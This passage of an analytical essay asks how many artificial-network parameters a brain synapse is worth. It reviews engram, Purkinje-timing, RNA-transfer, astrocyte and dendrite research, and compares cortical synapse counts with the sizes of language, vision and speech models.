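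Experiments that alter synapses directly are more convincing. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues taught rats to fear a pulse of light that activated the nerve fibres carrying sound signals to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. A pattern of stimulation that weakens synapses made the fear response disappear, and one that strengthens them brought it back. The review *Optogenetics* describes a similar result by Roy, Arons and colleagues in mice with an early form of Alzheimer's disease. Strengthening the synapses onto cells that had been active during learning restored the cells' dendritic spines and the mice's long-term memory.

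Changing synapses can remove or restore a memory, but that doesn't prove that synapses hold all of it. Cutting the wire to a hard disk also makes its contents unavailable, though the wire doesn't store them. *The molecular biology of memory*, a 2012 review by Eric Kandel, adds that strengthening one synapse can't store a complex memory, which takes coordinated changes across many neurons.

### Recall without stronger synapses

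An engram is the physical trace of a memory, and engram cells are the neurons that carry part of it. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* cites a 2015 experiment by Ryan and colleagues on these cells as one of the most significant challenges to the view that memory is stored only in synapses.

The team gave mice an electric shock in a particular box. A genetic technique made the hippocampal neurons active at the time produce a channel that opens in blue light, so the researchers could later use light to make the same neurons fire. Right after training, they gave some of the mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, including those needed for lasting synaptic strengthening.

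The next day, the drugged mice froze much less in the box than untreated mice did, which suggested they had forgotten the shock. Their labelled cells also lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines found in untreated mice. But when the team shone blue light on these cells in a different box, both groups froze equally often. The drugged mice still showed little fear when the team returned them to the original box a day later. Mice that had never received a shock didn't freeze in response to the light, so the light alone didn't cause the freezing.

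Other experiments have extended the result to ordinary forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labelled cells in mice that received shocks at 17 days old. Mice normally forget what they learn at that age, but light still made these mice freeze at 63 days old. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* reports that light also brought back a weak memory of an object's location a day after training, when mice could no longer recall it unaided.

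*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* takes the 2015 result to suggest that memory is stored independently of changes in synaptic weight. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't mean the memory is stored outside synapses. Ryan and colleagues found that labelled cells in one part of the hippocampus were more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next part than to unlabelled ones, and that the drug didn't affect this. They proposed that this pattern of connections holds the memory, while stronger synapses help natural cues reach it. The information would then lie in the wiring, which this report counts as synaptic storage.

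The light also bypassed a step in normal recall by activating the right cells directly, so the sight and smell of the box didn't have to. A memory needs both a set of cells and a way for the right cue to activate them, and in the drugged mice the cue could no longer do this.

### A time interval in a single cell

If a tone always comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff, so its brain has stored the length of the interval. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum control the blink. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second and hold back the cells they connect to, so a pause in their firing just before the puff triggers the blink.

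Synaptic strength alone doesn't explain the timing, because a stronger synapse makes a cell respond more rather than later. *Flow of Time* summarises the usual explanation, in which the cerebellum's many granule cells are active at different times after a stimulus. The Purkinje cell could then learn the interval by adjusting its synapses from the granule cells that are active at the right time.

Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this in ferrets by bypassing the granule cells' changing activity. They electrically stimulated the granule cells' axons, called parallel fibres, and replaced the air puff with stimulation of another input, the climbing fibre. The parallel fibre input therefore carried no pattern that could mark time, yet the Purkinje cells learned to pause at the right moment.

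The pause survived a drug that blocked the effect of neighbouring inhibitory cells, which could otherwise have produced it. Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* that blocking a glutamate receptor called mGluR7 at the parallel fibre synapses prevented the pause. They conclude that the Purkinje cell itself measures, stores and reproduces the interval.

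Their analysis of individual trials supports this. The pause was a single long gap between spikes, and it started and ended later when the trained interval was longer. One volley of input spikes triggered it, and further volleys made no difference. The start and end times varied almost independently from trial to trial, which suggests that the cell reads the stored interval twice.

Johansson (2015), in *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism*, proposes a molecular explanation. Glutamate activates mGluR7, which starts a chain of reactions that opens potassium channels and silences the cell. During learning, the cell would select regulatory proteins that make this chain start and stop at the right times. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* notes that the exact mechanism is still unknown.

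The result is strong evidence that a cell can learn timing without a timed input, although it comes from animals whose forebrains the researchers had disconnected, with electrical pulses in place of natural signals. A normal animal might use granule cell activity as well. Johansson also concludes that the brain's capacity for storing information is many times larger than people had realised, which doesn't follow from storing one interval. Blink conditioning works for intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds. If a cell could tell apart intervals that differ by 20%, the number of levels would be

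log 20 ÷ log 1.2 ≈ 16

or 4 bits. A Purkinje cell with 200,000 synapses could store far more than that in their strengths.

The parameter count would be larger if each Purkinje cell synapse had its own timer, as *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes. Each of these synapses would then have two adjustable numbers, a strength and an interval, so its k would be 2. But Purkinje cells have at most about 3 trillion of the brain's roughly 200 trillion synapses, so this would raise the whole-brain count by only about 1.5%. Nobody has shown that cortical neurons store intervals in this way.

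### Excitability and the transfer of memory by RNA

Learning can also change a neuron's excitability, meaning how readily it fires in response to a given input. Excitability depends largely on the ion channels in the neuron's membrane. For example, closing some of its potassium channels makes a neuron fire more. In an artificial neural network, the counterpart is a change in a unit's bias.

A neuron with 10,000 synapses has only a few such settings, and each affects all of the neuron's inputs together. If a neuron responds equally to a cat and a dog, making it more excitable strengthens both responses. To respond only to the cat, it needs different synaptic strengths or different connections.

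*Aplysia* uses excitability for a simple kind of memory called sensitisation. After several shocks to the tail, the animal withdraws its siphon, a fleshy spout, for much longer when touched. Its synapses change, and its sensory neurons also become more excitable.

Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, tried to transfer this memory between animals. They shocked one group over two days, extracted RNA from the animals' nervous systems and injected it into seven untrained animals. Seven others received RNA from animals that had not been shocked. A day later, the animals given RNA from shocked donors kept their siphons withdrawn for 38 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the others.

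The effect also depended on DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that changes which genes a cell uses. The seven animals that received RNA from trained donors and a drug that blocks methylation withdrew for 1.4 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds for the three that received the RNA without the drug.

The team then added RNA to neurons in a dish. RNA from trained animals made sensory neurons fire 57% more spikes on average, while RNA from untrained animals was followed by a 36% decrease. Motor neurons didn't change significantly. The average strength of synapses between sensory and motor neurons didn't differ significantly either, although 5 of 32 synapses treated with RNA from trained animals strengthened by more than 150%.

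*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls this the strongest challenge so far to synaptic storage. There are good reasons to doubt the result, because the groups were small and many laboratories had failed to reproduce similar claims made about other animals in the 1960s. Bédécarrats and colleagues acknowledge this history, but argue that their case is stronger because the RNA reproduced specific changes known to occur in sensitised animals. They didn't identify which RNA was responsible or how it entered the neurons. Carney (2018) uses the more cautious term "memory-like" in her title, *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*.

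Even if the result holds up, it is weak evidence of how much RNA can store. Sensitisation is a general increase in a reflex, so a signal that makes sensory neurons more excitable could produce it without carrying information about what happened to the donor. A much better test would be to train two groups of animals to respond to different stimuli and see whether animals given their RNA showed the same difference.

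### Arguments for a molecular store

The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that the brain must store facts, such as the length of an interval, in a form it can later use in calculations. Changes in synaptic strength make one event more likely to call up another, but it is hard to see how they encode a number. He and Adam King have argued that the basic unit of memory will turn out to be a molecule or part of one, since a synapse takes two neurons and many molecules to make. A molecule could also persist while synapses are lost and replaced.

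*The Synaptic Theory of Memory* replies that needing two neurons is an advantage, because an association links the cells that represent one thing with the cells that represent another, and a synapse is such a link. This answers the objection about size but not the one about numbers. Artificial networks answer that one better, because experiments with invented biographies showed that they can store dates and other quantities in ordinary weights.

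*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* says the molecular view has a theoretical advantage because synaptic change could help record a memory that a more stable molecule then stores. It also says that the theory still lacks substantial evidence of a working mechanism. RNA and DNA can hold information, but no one has shown that a brain writes a particular experience into such a molecule and reads it back in time to act on it.

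Samuel Gershman's 2023 account combines the two views. *Of molecules and memories*, an episode of the Many Minds podcast about his account, mentions two of his reasons for looking beyond synapses: some memories survive the destruction of many synapses, and single-celled organisms seem to learn without any. Gershman suggests that molecules inside neurons store a general model of how hidden causes produce what an animal observes, while synapses store the animal's beliefs about which causes are at work. For example, molecules might store how often a shock follows a tone in a dangerous place, while synapses might store the animal's belief about whether it is in such a place.

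If this theory is right, both stores hold learned numbers, so the parameter count would have to include the molecular ones. But the theory is a proposal for how the brain might divide the work, and it includes no measurement of how much either store holds.

### Astrocytes

Memory may also involve astrocytes, star-shaped non-neuronal cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. Astrocytes don't fire spikes, but their calcium levels change in response to neurotransmitters, and they can influence the synapses they touch.

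*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023), by Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, presents a theoretical model in which these branches also affect one another, so activity at one synapse can alter the signal at another. The network could then store memories in the strengths of the links between branches. The model is related to dense associative memories, a version of the Hopfield network that can store more patterns. The number of patterns a Hopfield network can store grows in proportion to its number of neurons, N, while in a dense version with links among groups of four neurons it can grow in proportion to N³.

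The gain comes with many more adjustable numbers. A fully connected network of N neurons has about N² synapses, each with its own astrocyte branch, so there are about N⁴ pairs of branches. A pattern takes about N bits to specify, so N³ patterns take about N⁴ bits, which is a roughly constant number of bits per pair. An astrocyte that touched 100,000 synapses would have about 5 billion pairs. If learning could set a separate number for each pair, astrocytes would hold far more numbers than synapses do, but a real cell is very unlikely to control every pair independently.

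Animal experiments connect astrocytes to recall. A team led by Benjamin Deneen at Baylor College of Medicine reported in 2024 that learning switched on an activity-related gene in some astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus. Reactivating those astrocytes prompted recall, and deleting another gene from them impaired recall. This shows that astrocytes can help control which memories come back, but they may do so by changing how the surrounding neurons and synapses behave, without storing the content themselves.

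### How much could storage outside synapses add?

Millidge's allowance of five parameters per neuron could cover its threshold and how quickly it stops responding to a steady input, among other things. For 86 billion neurons this gives

5 × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ = 4.3 × 10¹¹

extra parameters, or 0.43% of 10¹⁴ synapses. With 200 trillion synapses the share is about 0.2%. It would take more than 1,100 learned numbers per neuron to match even the lower synapse count.

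A molecular store could be much larger, because one molecule can hold many bits. It overtakes the synapses when the number of bits per neuron, N, satisfies

N > (synapses × bits per synapse) ÷ neurons

| Synapses | Bits per synapse | Bits per neuron needed to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 | about 1,160 |
| 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | about 5,470 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | about 2,330 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | about 10,900 |

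These thresholds are low for a molecule. Each unit of RNA holds 2 bits, like a base pair of DNA, so a strand of 580 units could hold 1,160 bits. (The table assumes that every neuron has such a store. If only the 16 billion cortical neurons had one, the thresholds would be about five times higher.)

Neurons therefore have enough space for a large molecular memory. The amount of learning needed to fill it is a more serious objection than space. A million learned bits in each neuron would total 8.6 × 10¹⁶ bits across the brain. Storing them over a billion seconds would take 86 million bits per second, 430 times the rate calculated earlier for one learned bit in every synapse. Experiments so far suggest much less storage, perhaps 4 bits for an interval in a Purkinje cell, and they give no clear figure for RNA.

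### Can a few numbers have a large influence?

A network can learn a lot by changing only a small share of its parameters. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) kept networks' random weights fixed and trained only the biases. One network had 32,000 units between its input and output, each with a learned bias, compared with about 25 million parameters in a fully trained network of the same size. It learned seven image tasks, including handwritten digits, items of clothing and characters from several scripts, using the same weights throughout and a separate set of biases for each task.

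The network did about as well as the fully trained one on most of the tasks and significantly worse on only one. Its biases made up about 0.13% of the parameters for each task. One threshold per neuron in the brain would be a similar share, about 0.09% of 10¹⁴ synapses. The small number of thresholds is therefore not a good reason to dismiss changes in excitability.

Williams and colleagues also prove that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. A very large random network will contain, by chance, units with almost exactly the weights that a smaller trained network would need. Learning can select these units by making the biases of all the other units so negative that they never respond.

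A layer needs many random units to include the right ones by chance. Suppose a unit needs three particular weights, each within 0.05 of its target, and random weights lie between −1 and 1. Each weight has a 1 in 20 chance of being close enough, so only about one unit in 8,000 will have all three. With hundreds of weights per unit, a match is practically impossible. Williams and colleagues say that trained networks need far fewer units than their proof suggests, but bias-only learning still takes a much wider layer.

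The fairest comparison for k is between networks with the same number of learned parameters. With 32,000 parameters, a fully trained network would have only about 40 units in its middle layer, while a network that learns only biases would have 32,000. On the clothing images, the bias-only networks did about as well as the fully trained ones, though slightly worse at larger sizes. So in this test a learned bias is worth about as much as a learned weight, not hundreds of times more. Adding five such parameters per neuron to a brain whose synapses also learn would raise the parameter count by less than 1%.

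The result could lower k if the brain also had mostly random synapses and learned mainly by changing its thresholds. Evidence that changing particular synapses removes and restores memories counts against that. The biases may also depend on synapses. Williams and colleagues treat biases as constant inputs, which in a brain can come from other regions, and they cite evidence that learning changes such connections from the amygdala to the cortex.

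## Do dendrites make a synapse worth more than one weight?

Dendrites let a neuron compute much more than a weighted sum, but they probably add little to k, the number of parameters per synapse. In the best-known experiment, an artificial network needed about 10 million parameters to imitate a single simulated neuron. Those parameters describe how the neuron works, not what it has learned, and a model could reuse them for every neuron of the same type. A better reason to raise k is that learning may determine which dendritic branch an input joins.

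### Local spikes and the two-layer neuron

The voltage equation given at the start adds up the effects of spikes regardless of where they arrive. Simple addition fails when several active synapses sit close together on one branch. Together they can raise the local voltage enough to remove the magnesium block from their NMDA receptors. More current then flows in, which raises the voltage further and unblocks more receptors, producing a spike that stays within the branch.

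In slices of rat cortex, two weak inputs 20 to 40 micrometres apart on the same branch have a combined effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. When the inputs are stronger and their combined effect at the soma reaches about 3 millivolts, it is roughly 2.6 times that sum. Very strong inputs produce slightly less than their sum, probably because the branch is delivering about as much current as it can. Inputs on different branches produce close to their sum at any strength. The boost on a shared branch disappears if the inputs arrive more than about 40 milliseconds apart. Blocking NMDA receptors removed it in seven of ten neurons and greatly reduced it in the other three.

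A formula from Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, fits this pattern. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus and found that they could predict its firing rate by treating each of its several dozen thin branches as a unit in an artificial network:

y = f[c₁ × s(n₁) + c₂ × s(n₂) + …]

Here n₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs on the first branch, n₂ the sum on the second, and so on. The S-shaped function s turns each sum into that branch's output. c₁ and c₂ set how strongly each branch affects the soma, and f converts the total into a firing rate.

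Suppose a neuron has eight branches, every weight and every c is 1, and s(n) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − n)). A branch then responds at half strength to five active synapses and can never produce more than 1.

| Active synapses | Arrangement | Total reaching the soma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | All on one branch | 1.00 |
| 8 | One on each branch | 0.14 |
| 16 | All on one branch | 1.05 |
| 16 | Eight on each of two branches | 1.95 |

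If the neuron fires when the total exceeds 0.5, eight inputs make it fire when they share a branch but not when they are spread out. Putting 16 inputs on one branch wastes half of them, because eight already bring that branch close to its maximum.

The formula still has only one weight per synapse. Even if learning could also set each branch's c, a neuron with 50 branches and 10,000 synapses would gain 50 parameters, or 0.5%. The functions s and f come from the cell's physical properties, so they add computation but not a learned number for each synapse.

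The formula also leaves out timing. Branco, Clark and Häusser (2010), in *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences in Cortical Neurons*, activated synapses along single dendrites in different orders. The order changed the voltage at the soma and whether the neuron fired. A full imitation of a neuron therefore has to track when each input arrived.

### Networks that imitate one neuron

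Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of rat cortex. The simulation has 12 ion channels in each section of dendrite and 1,278 inputs, half excitatory and half inhibitory, which together receive about as many spikes as 10,000 real synapses would. For each millisecond, the networks had to predict the voltage at the soma and whether the neuron fired.

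Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. This type of network applies the same filters at successive moments, as an image network applies them at successive positions. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

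For spikes, the network had an AUC of 0.991. If we pick one millisecond with a spike and one without at random, the network gives a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The score makes the predictions look slightly better than they are, because the neuron fires only about once a second. At the 0.2% false-positive rate that Beniaguev and colleagues used, the network raises about two false alarms a second, although some of these are real spikes that it predicted a millisecond early or late.

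The team then simplified the neuron to find out what made it hard to imitate.

| Simulated neuron | Hidden part of a network that matches it |
| --- | --- |
| Simple neuron that sums 100 inputs and fires at a threshold | 1 unit |
| One branch with 9 synapses that have NMDA receptors | 4 units |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units |
| Full layer 5 neuron | 7 layers of 128 channels |

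NMDA receptors evidently account for most of the depth. But modelling a layer 5 neuron without them still takes many more hidden units than modelling the simple neuron, so its shape and other ion channels matter too. The four units for the single branch are easy to interpret. One of them responds when activity moves along the branch towards the soma, the kind of sensitivity to order that Branco and colleagues had found.

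Beniaguev and colleagues' network had seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 channels in total. They described it as an upper limit, since they had tried only two kinds of architecture and a much smaller network might do as well. Readers soon turned the total into a rule of thumb of about 1000 artificial neurons per biological neuron. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, concluded that people who ignore the result probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains compared with artificial networks.

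*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents one. Its model has memory units that each fade at their own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these units based on their current contents and the latest inputs. A second version, Branch-ELM, first takes weighted sums of neighbouring inputs, as if they were on the same branch, and passes only these sums to the small network. The table compares models of the same simulated neuron that all reach an AUC of about 0.991 or more.

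| Model | Parameters | Parameters per input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | about 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 208 |
| Expressive leaky memory (ELM) neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 6.3 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM reported | 5,329 | 4.2 |

The number of parameters per input falls by a factor of almost 2,000 although the neuron stays the same. This number depends heavily on how well the network's design suits the task, so 7,800 mostly measures how badly a general-purpose network suits it. The smallest models have an advantage, though, because Spieler and colleagues gave them information about which inputs were neighbours. Without it, their predictions got worse.

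All these figures are for a rat neuron, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues reported action potentials in the dendrites of human layer 2/3 neurons, which Spieler and colleagues cite as evidence that single cortical neurons are sophisticated. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest comparing species by how large a network has to be to fit their neurons. That would be a sensible measure of how complex the neurons are, but not of how much they have learned.

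### Parameters that imitate and parameters that learn

The rat simulation shows this difference clearly because its neuron hadn't learned anything. Beniaguev and colleagues gave all its excitatory synapses the same maximum strength, and did the same for the inhibitory ones. The 10 million parameters therefore describe the effects of the neuron's shape, ion channels and receptors, rather than any memories.

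If learning gave each synapse its own strength, a model could store one number per synapse, use it to scale the input, and leave the rest of the imitation network unchanged. Beniaguev and colleagues describe cortical networks similarly, with learning changing only the input layer. In their account, the hidden layers' weights stay fixed because they represent how that neuron turns inputs into outputs.

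All neurons of the same type could then share one imitation network. If it has M parameters and serves N neurons with n synapses each, then

k = 1 + M ÷ (N × n)

With 10 million shared parameters and 10,000 synapses per neuron, k is 1,001 for a single neuron, 2 for a thousand neurons and 1.001 for a million. The cortex has billions of neurons, so the shared parameters would add little to k even if there were thousands of neuron types. An image network shares weights in the same way, storing each filter once.

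The formula makes sharing look simpler than it is, because neurons of the same type have differently shaped dendrites. A shared network would need some description of each dendritic tree, such as the lengths of its branches and how they connect. That adds parameters for each branch, but a branch can hold hundreds of synapses, so it can add few per synapse. Much of the shape also probably comes from growth rules and chance.

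A more serious objection is that learning might adjust the dendrites separately in each neuron. The smallest Branch-ELM suggests how much this could add. It takes 45 weighted sums of 65 inputs each, which use 2,925 parameters, more than the number of inputs because the groups overlap. The other 2,404 parameters describe how the neuron combines these sums and retains them over time. If learning could set all 2,404 separately in each neuron, k would be about 1.24 for a neuron with 10,000 synapses, and about 2.9 for one with only the simulation's 1,278 inputs.

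Spieler and colleagues trained models of single neurons on difficult tasks, including one that asks whether a path connects two dots in an image of 128 × 128 pixels. Reading the image one pixel at a time, the model answered correctly 77% of the time. But the models for such tasks had about 100,000 parameters or more, and the training procedure was not biologically realistic, so the team warns against drawing direct conclusions about what real neurons can learn. They say that a neuron learning as their model does would probably need plasticity beyond its synapses, and that the extent of such plasticity is still debated.

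Sharing parameters saves storage but not computation, since the model still has to run the network separately for every neuron. Suppose each parameter takes part in 2 FLOP every millisecond. With 10 million parameters, one neuron then needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and 16 billion cortical neurons need

1.6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

Using the Branch-ELM with 8,104 parameters would lower this to about 3 × 10¹⁷. That is just above the range Carlsmith finds plausible, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and well below 10²¹, which he thinks has less than a 10% chance of being too low. Both totals assume that every cortical neuron is as complex as the rat neuron and that the model has to update each one every millisecond, so they are probably higher than needed to match what a person can do.

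This matters for forecasts like Cotra's, in which a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed also raises the parameter count. If complex dendrites justify the higher estimate, the forecaster should also raise the ratio of computation to parameters, because a model that shares its dendritic machinery across neurons does far more computation per stored parameter.

### Choosing a branch

Dendrites could still increase what a synapse stores, because a synapse's effect depends on its neighbours. Suppose a synapse carries a signal for whiskers. On a branch whose other synapses carry signals for fur and pointed ears, it can help trigger a local spike when a cat appears. On another branch, it might do almost nothing. Learning could therefore store information in which branch a synapse is on, even if all synapses had the same strength.

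In 1999, Poirazi and Mel, in *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration*, calculated how much this could add. In their model, each site on the neuron receives one of d input lines, every synapse has a strength of 1, and a line can connect at several sites. If the neuron simply adds its inputs, all that matters is how many sites each line has. For n sites, the number of bits is

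log₂ C(n + d − 1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If the neuron instead has m branches with j sites each, and each branch applies its own S-shaped function, it also matters which lines share a branch. The number of bits becomes

log₂ C(A + m − 1, m), where A = C(j + d − 1, j)

A is the number of different sets of inputs that one branch can have. (Poirazi and Mel double both results, because their neuron has a second set of sites with negative effects.)

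With 10,000 sites and 400 input lines, a neuron that simply adds its inputs has a capacity of about 2,400 bits, or 0.24 per site. If the sites are divided into 1,000 branches of ten, the capacity is about 56,000 bits, or 5.6 per site, which is 23 times as much. Poirazi and Mel also trained both kinds of neuron to sort random patterns into two classes, by repeatedly replacing a poorly performing synapse with a random new one. At an error rate of 2%, the neuron with branches learned up to 15 times as many patterns.

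These gains are large partly because the neuron without branches has so many duplicate synapses. With 400 lines and 10,000 sites, each line has 25 sites on average, and all 25 together set a single strength. Human cortical neurons seem to have far fewer duplicates, since axons in the mapped cubic millimetre usually made only one or two synapses on each partner. A real neuron also has dozens of thin branches rather than 1,000, so the table applies the same formulas to 50 branches with 200 sites each.

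| Input lines | Bits per site, simple addition | Bits per site, 50 branches | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.24 | 2.7 | 11-fold |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 3.5-fold |
| 40,000 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 2.5-fold |

In the last two rows, the branches add about 5 bits per synapse. This is close to log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, the information in a free choice among 50 branches. But real axons pass close to only some of a neuron's branches, so the choice isn't free. The earlier estimate of 3.2 bits per synapse for wiring already includes places on different branches of the same neuron, so adding 5 bits to it would count some choices twice. Local spikes can make more of those 3.2 bits useful, because they make the neuron's response depend on which branch a synapse is on.

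These are also raw bits, and the neuron can't retrieve most of them. To compare the theory with the simulations, Poirazi and Mel equated about 14 bits of calculated capacity with one learned pattern. Each pattern requires only a yes-or-no answer, so it is worth at most 1 bit. At that rate, 5.6 raw bits per site come to about 0.4 retrievable bits, within the range that other models of on-off synapses gave. Dividing this by 3.6 bits per parameter would make k about 0.1. The branches greatly improve a neuron that would otherwise waste its synapses, but in this model a synapse still has less capacity than an artificial weight.

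It is also unclear how well the brain can choose branches. Wright and colleagues found that synapses on apical dendrites strengthen when their neighbours are active, which gives the brain one way to group related inputs. But according to *Impact of structural plasticity on memory capacity* (Bozelos and Poirazi, 2017), little is known about how structural changes in neurons affect how well the brain stores and recalls memories.

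### Artificial networks with dendrites

If dendrites are useful, artificial networks can copy them. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) built networks in which each unit has several dendrites of its own. Each dendrite takes a weighted sum of a small part of the input image, applies a fixed function and passes the result to its unit through one more weight. Backpropagation trains all these weights.

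The layout saves parameters because most connections are missing. Take an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and ten possible answers. A fully connected network of this size has 535,818 parameters. Now let the 512 units be dendrites, two for each of the 256 units in the next layer, and let each dendrite receive 16 pixels:

512 × (16 + 1) + (512 + 256) + 10 × (256 + 1) = 12,042 parameters

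This is about 44 times fewer, although the number of units is the same. (The 16 pixels are an illustrative choice.)

Chavlis and Poirazi found that networks of this kind matched the best accuracy of fully connected networks while using 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters, depending on the set of images. They also overfitted less, meaning they were less prone to learning their training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the best dendritic network with restricted inputs got 57.0% right, compared with 49.1% for the best fully connected one. Giving every dendrite the whole image raised this to 60.1% but eliminated the reduction in parameters.

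Part of the benefit comes from sparse connections in general. Fully connected networks improved when each first-layer unit received only part of the image. Networks with random sparse connections came even closer to the performance of the dendritic networks, but the dendritic networks did better than both. However, other kinds of network easily outperform fully connected ones on images, and an ordinary trained network in the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues reached 89% on CIFAR-10. The results therefore don't show that dendrites would let the best current systems use fewer parameters.

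In these comparisons with fully connected networks, one synapse on a dendrite can fairly be described as worth 10 to 1,000 ordinary weights. But k by performance depends on the smallest trained network that does the same job, and designers can give that network dendrites too. Researchers can also test the effect of a neuron's complexity separately from its number of connections. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does this in networks of ELM neurons by adding memory units to each neuron while keeping its number of synapses fixed.

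In a dendritic network like Chavlis and Poirazi's, each synapse has one weight, and each dendrite adds two parameters: a bias and the weight of its connection to its unit. With 200 synapses per dendrite, these add 1% to the parameter count, so k would be about 1.01.

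## What do brains and models of known size show on the same tasks?

Artificial networks usually do a task with far fewer parameters than there are synapses in the brain tissue that does it. The gap is smallest for language and reaches a factor of hundreds or thousands for vision and hearing. But brains also use the same tissue for other work, and they learn from very little data, which could make many synapses useful even if each one stores almost nothing. The gap therefore doesn't show by itself that a synapse is equivalent to a tiny fraction of a parameter.

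### Language, vision and hearing

In 2022, Millidge compared brains and models on three abilities. He assigned each ability a share of the cortex, assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron, and compared the resulting synapse counts with the sizes of models at the time.

| Ability | Share of cortex | Synapses | Model parameters | Synapses per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | up to 6% | 400–700 billion | 280–540 billion (Gopher, PaLM) | 0.7–2.5 |
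| Vision | about 30% | 3–5 trillion | 0.1–0.9 billion (image classifiers, Stable Diffusion) | 3,000–50,000 |
| Hearing | about 7% | 0.7–1 trillion | 1.2 billion (the speech recogniser Whisper) | 600–800 |

Millidge thought language models were already within about a factor of ten of human performance, better at some tasks and worse at others, such as abstract logic. Since the sizes of brains and models also matched, he inferred that both need similar numbers of parameters for the same performance.

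The match depends on his low synapse count. At 10,000 synapses per neuron, which fits the best counts of human cortex, the language areas have 4 to 7 trillion synapses, or 7 to 25 synapses per parameter. The figures in the other two rows also rise about tenfold, though perhaps less for vision, because neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys have relatively few synapses.

The share of cortex is just as uncertain. Millidge assumed that language occupies Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which cover 3 of the roughly 50 regions on a standard map of the cortex, or about 6%. But the regions differ greatly in size, and 6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons would be 960 million, more than the 400 to 700 million he used. In brain scans, some areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond to sentences but not to music or arithmetic. But when people listen to stories, the meanings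 of the words affect activity across much of both hemispheres. People who lose most of their language after a stroke can often still do arithmetic and solve logic problems, so a chatbot that does all of these has to match more than the language areas. If its abilities correspond to a third of the cortex, or about 50 trillion synapses, a model with a trillion parameters has one parameter for every 50 synapses.

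The near-parity seems to depend on when the comparison was made. Some later models are larger, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025), which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. But much smaller models have matched PaLM on some tests. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (2024) has 3.8 billion parameters and scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, about the same as PaLM with 540 billion. On that exam, the ratio for Millidge's language areas rises from about one synapse per parameter to between 100 and 180. The exam covers only part of what people do with language, and Microsoft acknowledged that a model this small can't store many facts. Still, k by performance depends on the smallest network that can do the task, and the large models of 2022 were much larger than that.

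The published sizes of vision models have grown, but not to the trillions of parameters that Millidge's comparison suggested human-level vision would take. Google's image model ViT-22B (2023) has 22 billion parameters, and Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.1 (2025) has up to 14 billion. To explain the gap, Millidge suggested that artificial networks may be more efficient because they share weights across an image, or that the brain may be solving a harder problem, closer to interpreting and generating video. Weight sharing could account for a factor of several hundred, judging by the first layer of LeNet-5. The second explanation is probably right too, since people also use vision to judge distances and guide their hands, which a classifier that names the object in a photograph doesn't do.

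The gap hasn't closed for hearing either. The largest version of Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters, slightly more than Millidge's figure, and Nvidia's Parakeet (2025) makes fewer errors than Whisper on standard tests of English speech recognition with 0.6 billion. The auditory cortex also recognises voices, follows music and helps locate sounds, which these models don't have to do. But the models produce written sentences, and a person also needs the brain's language areas to do that.

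### Bees and image classifiers

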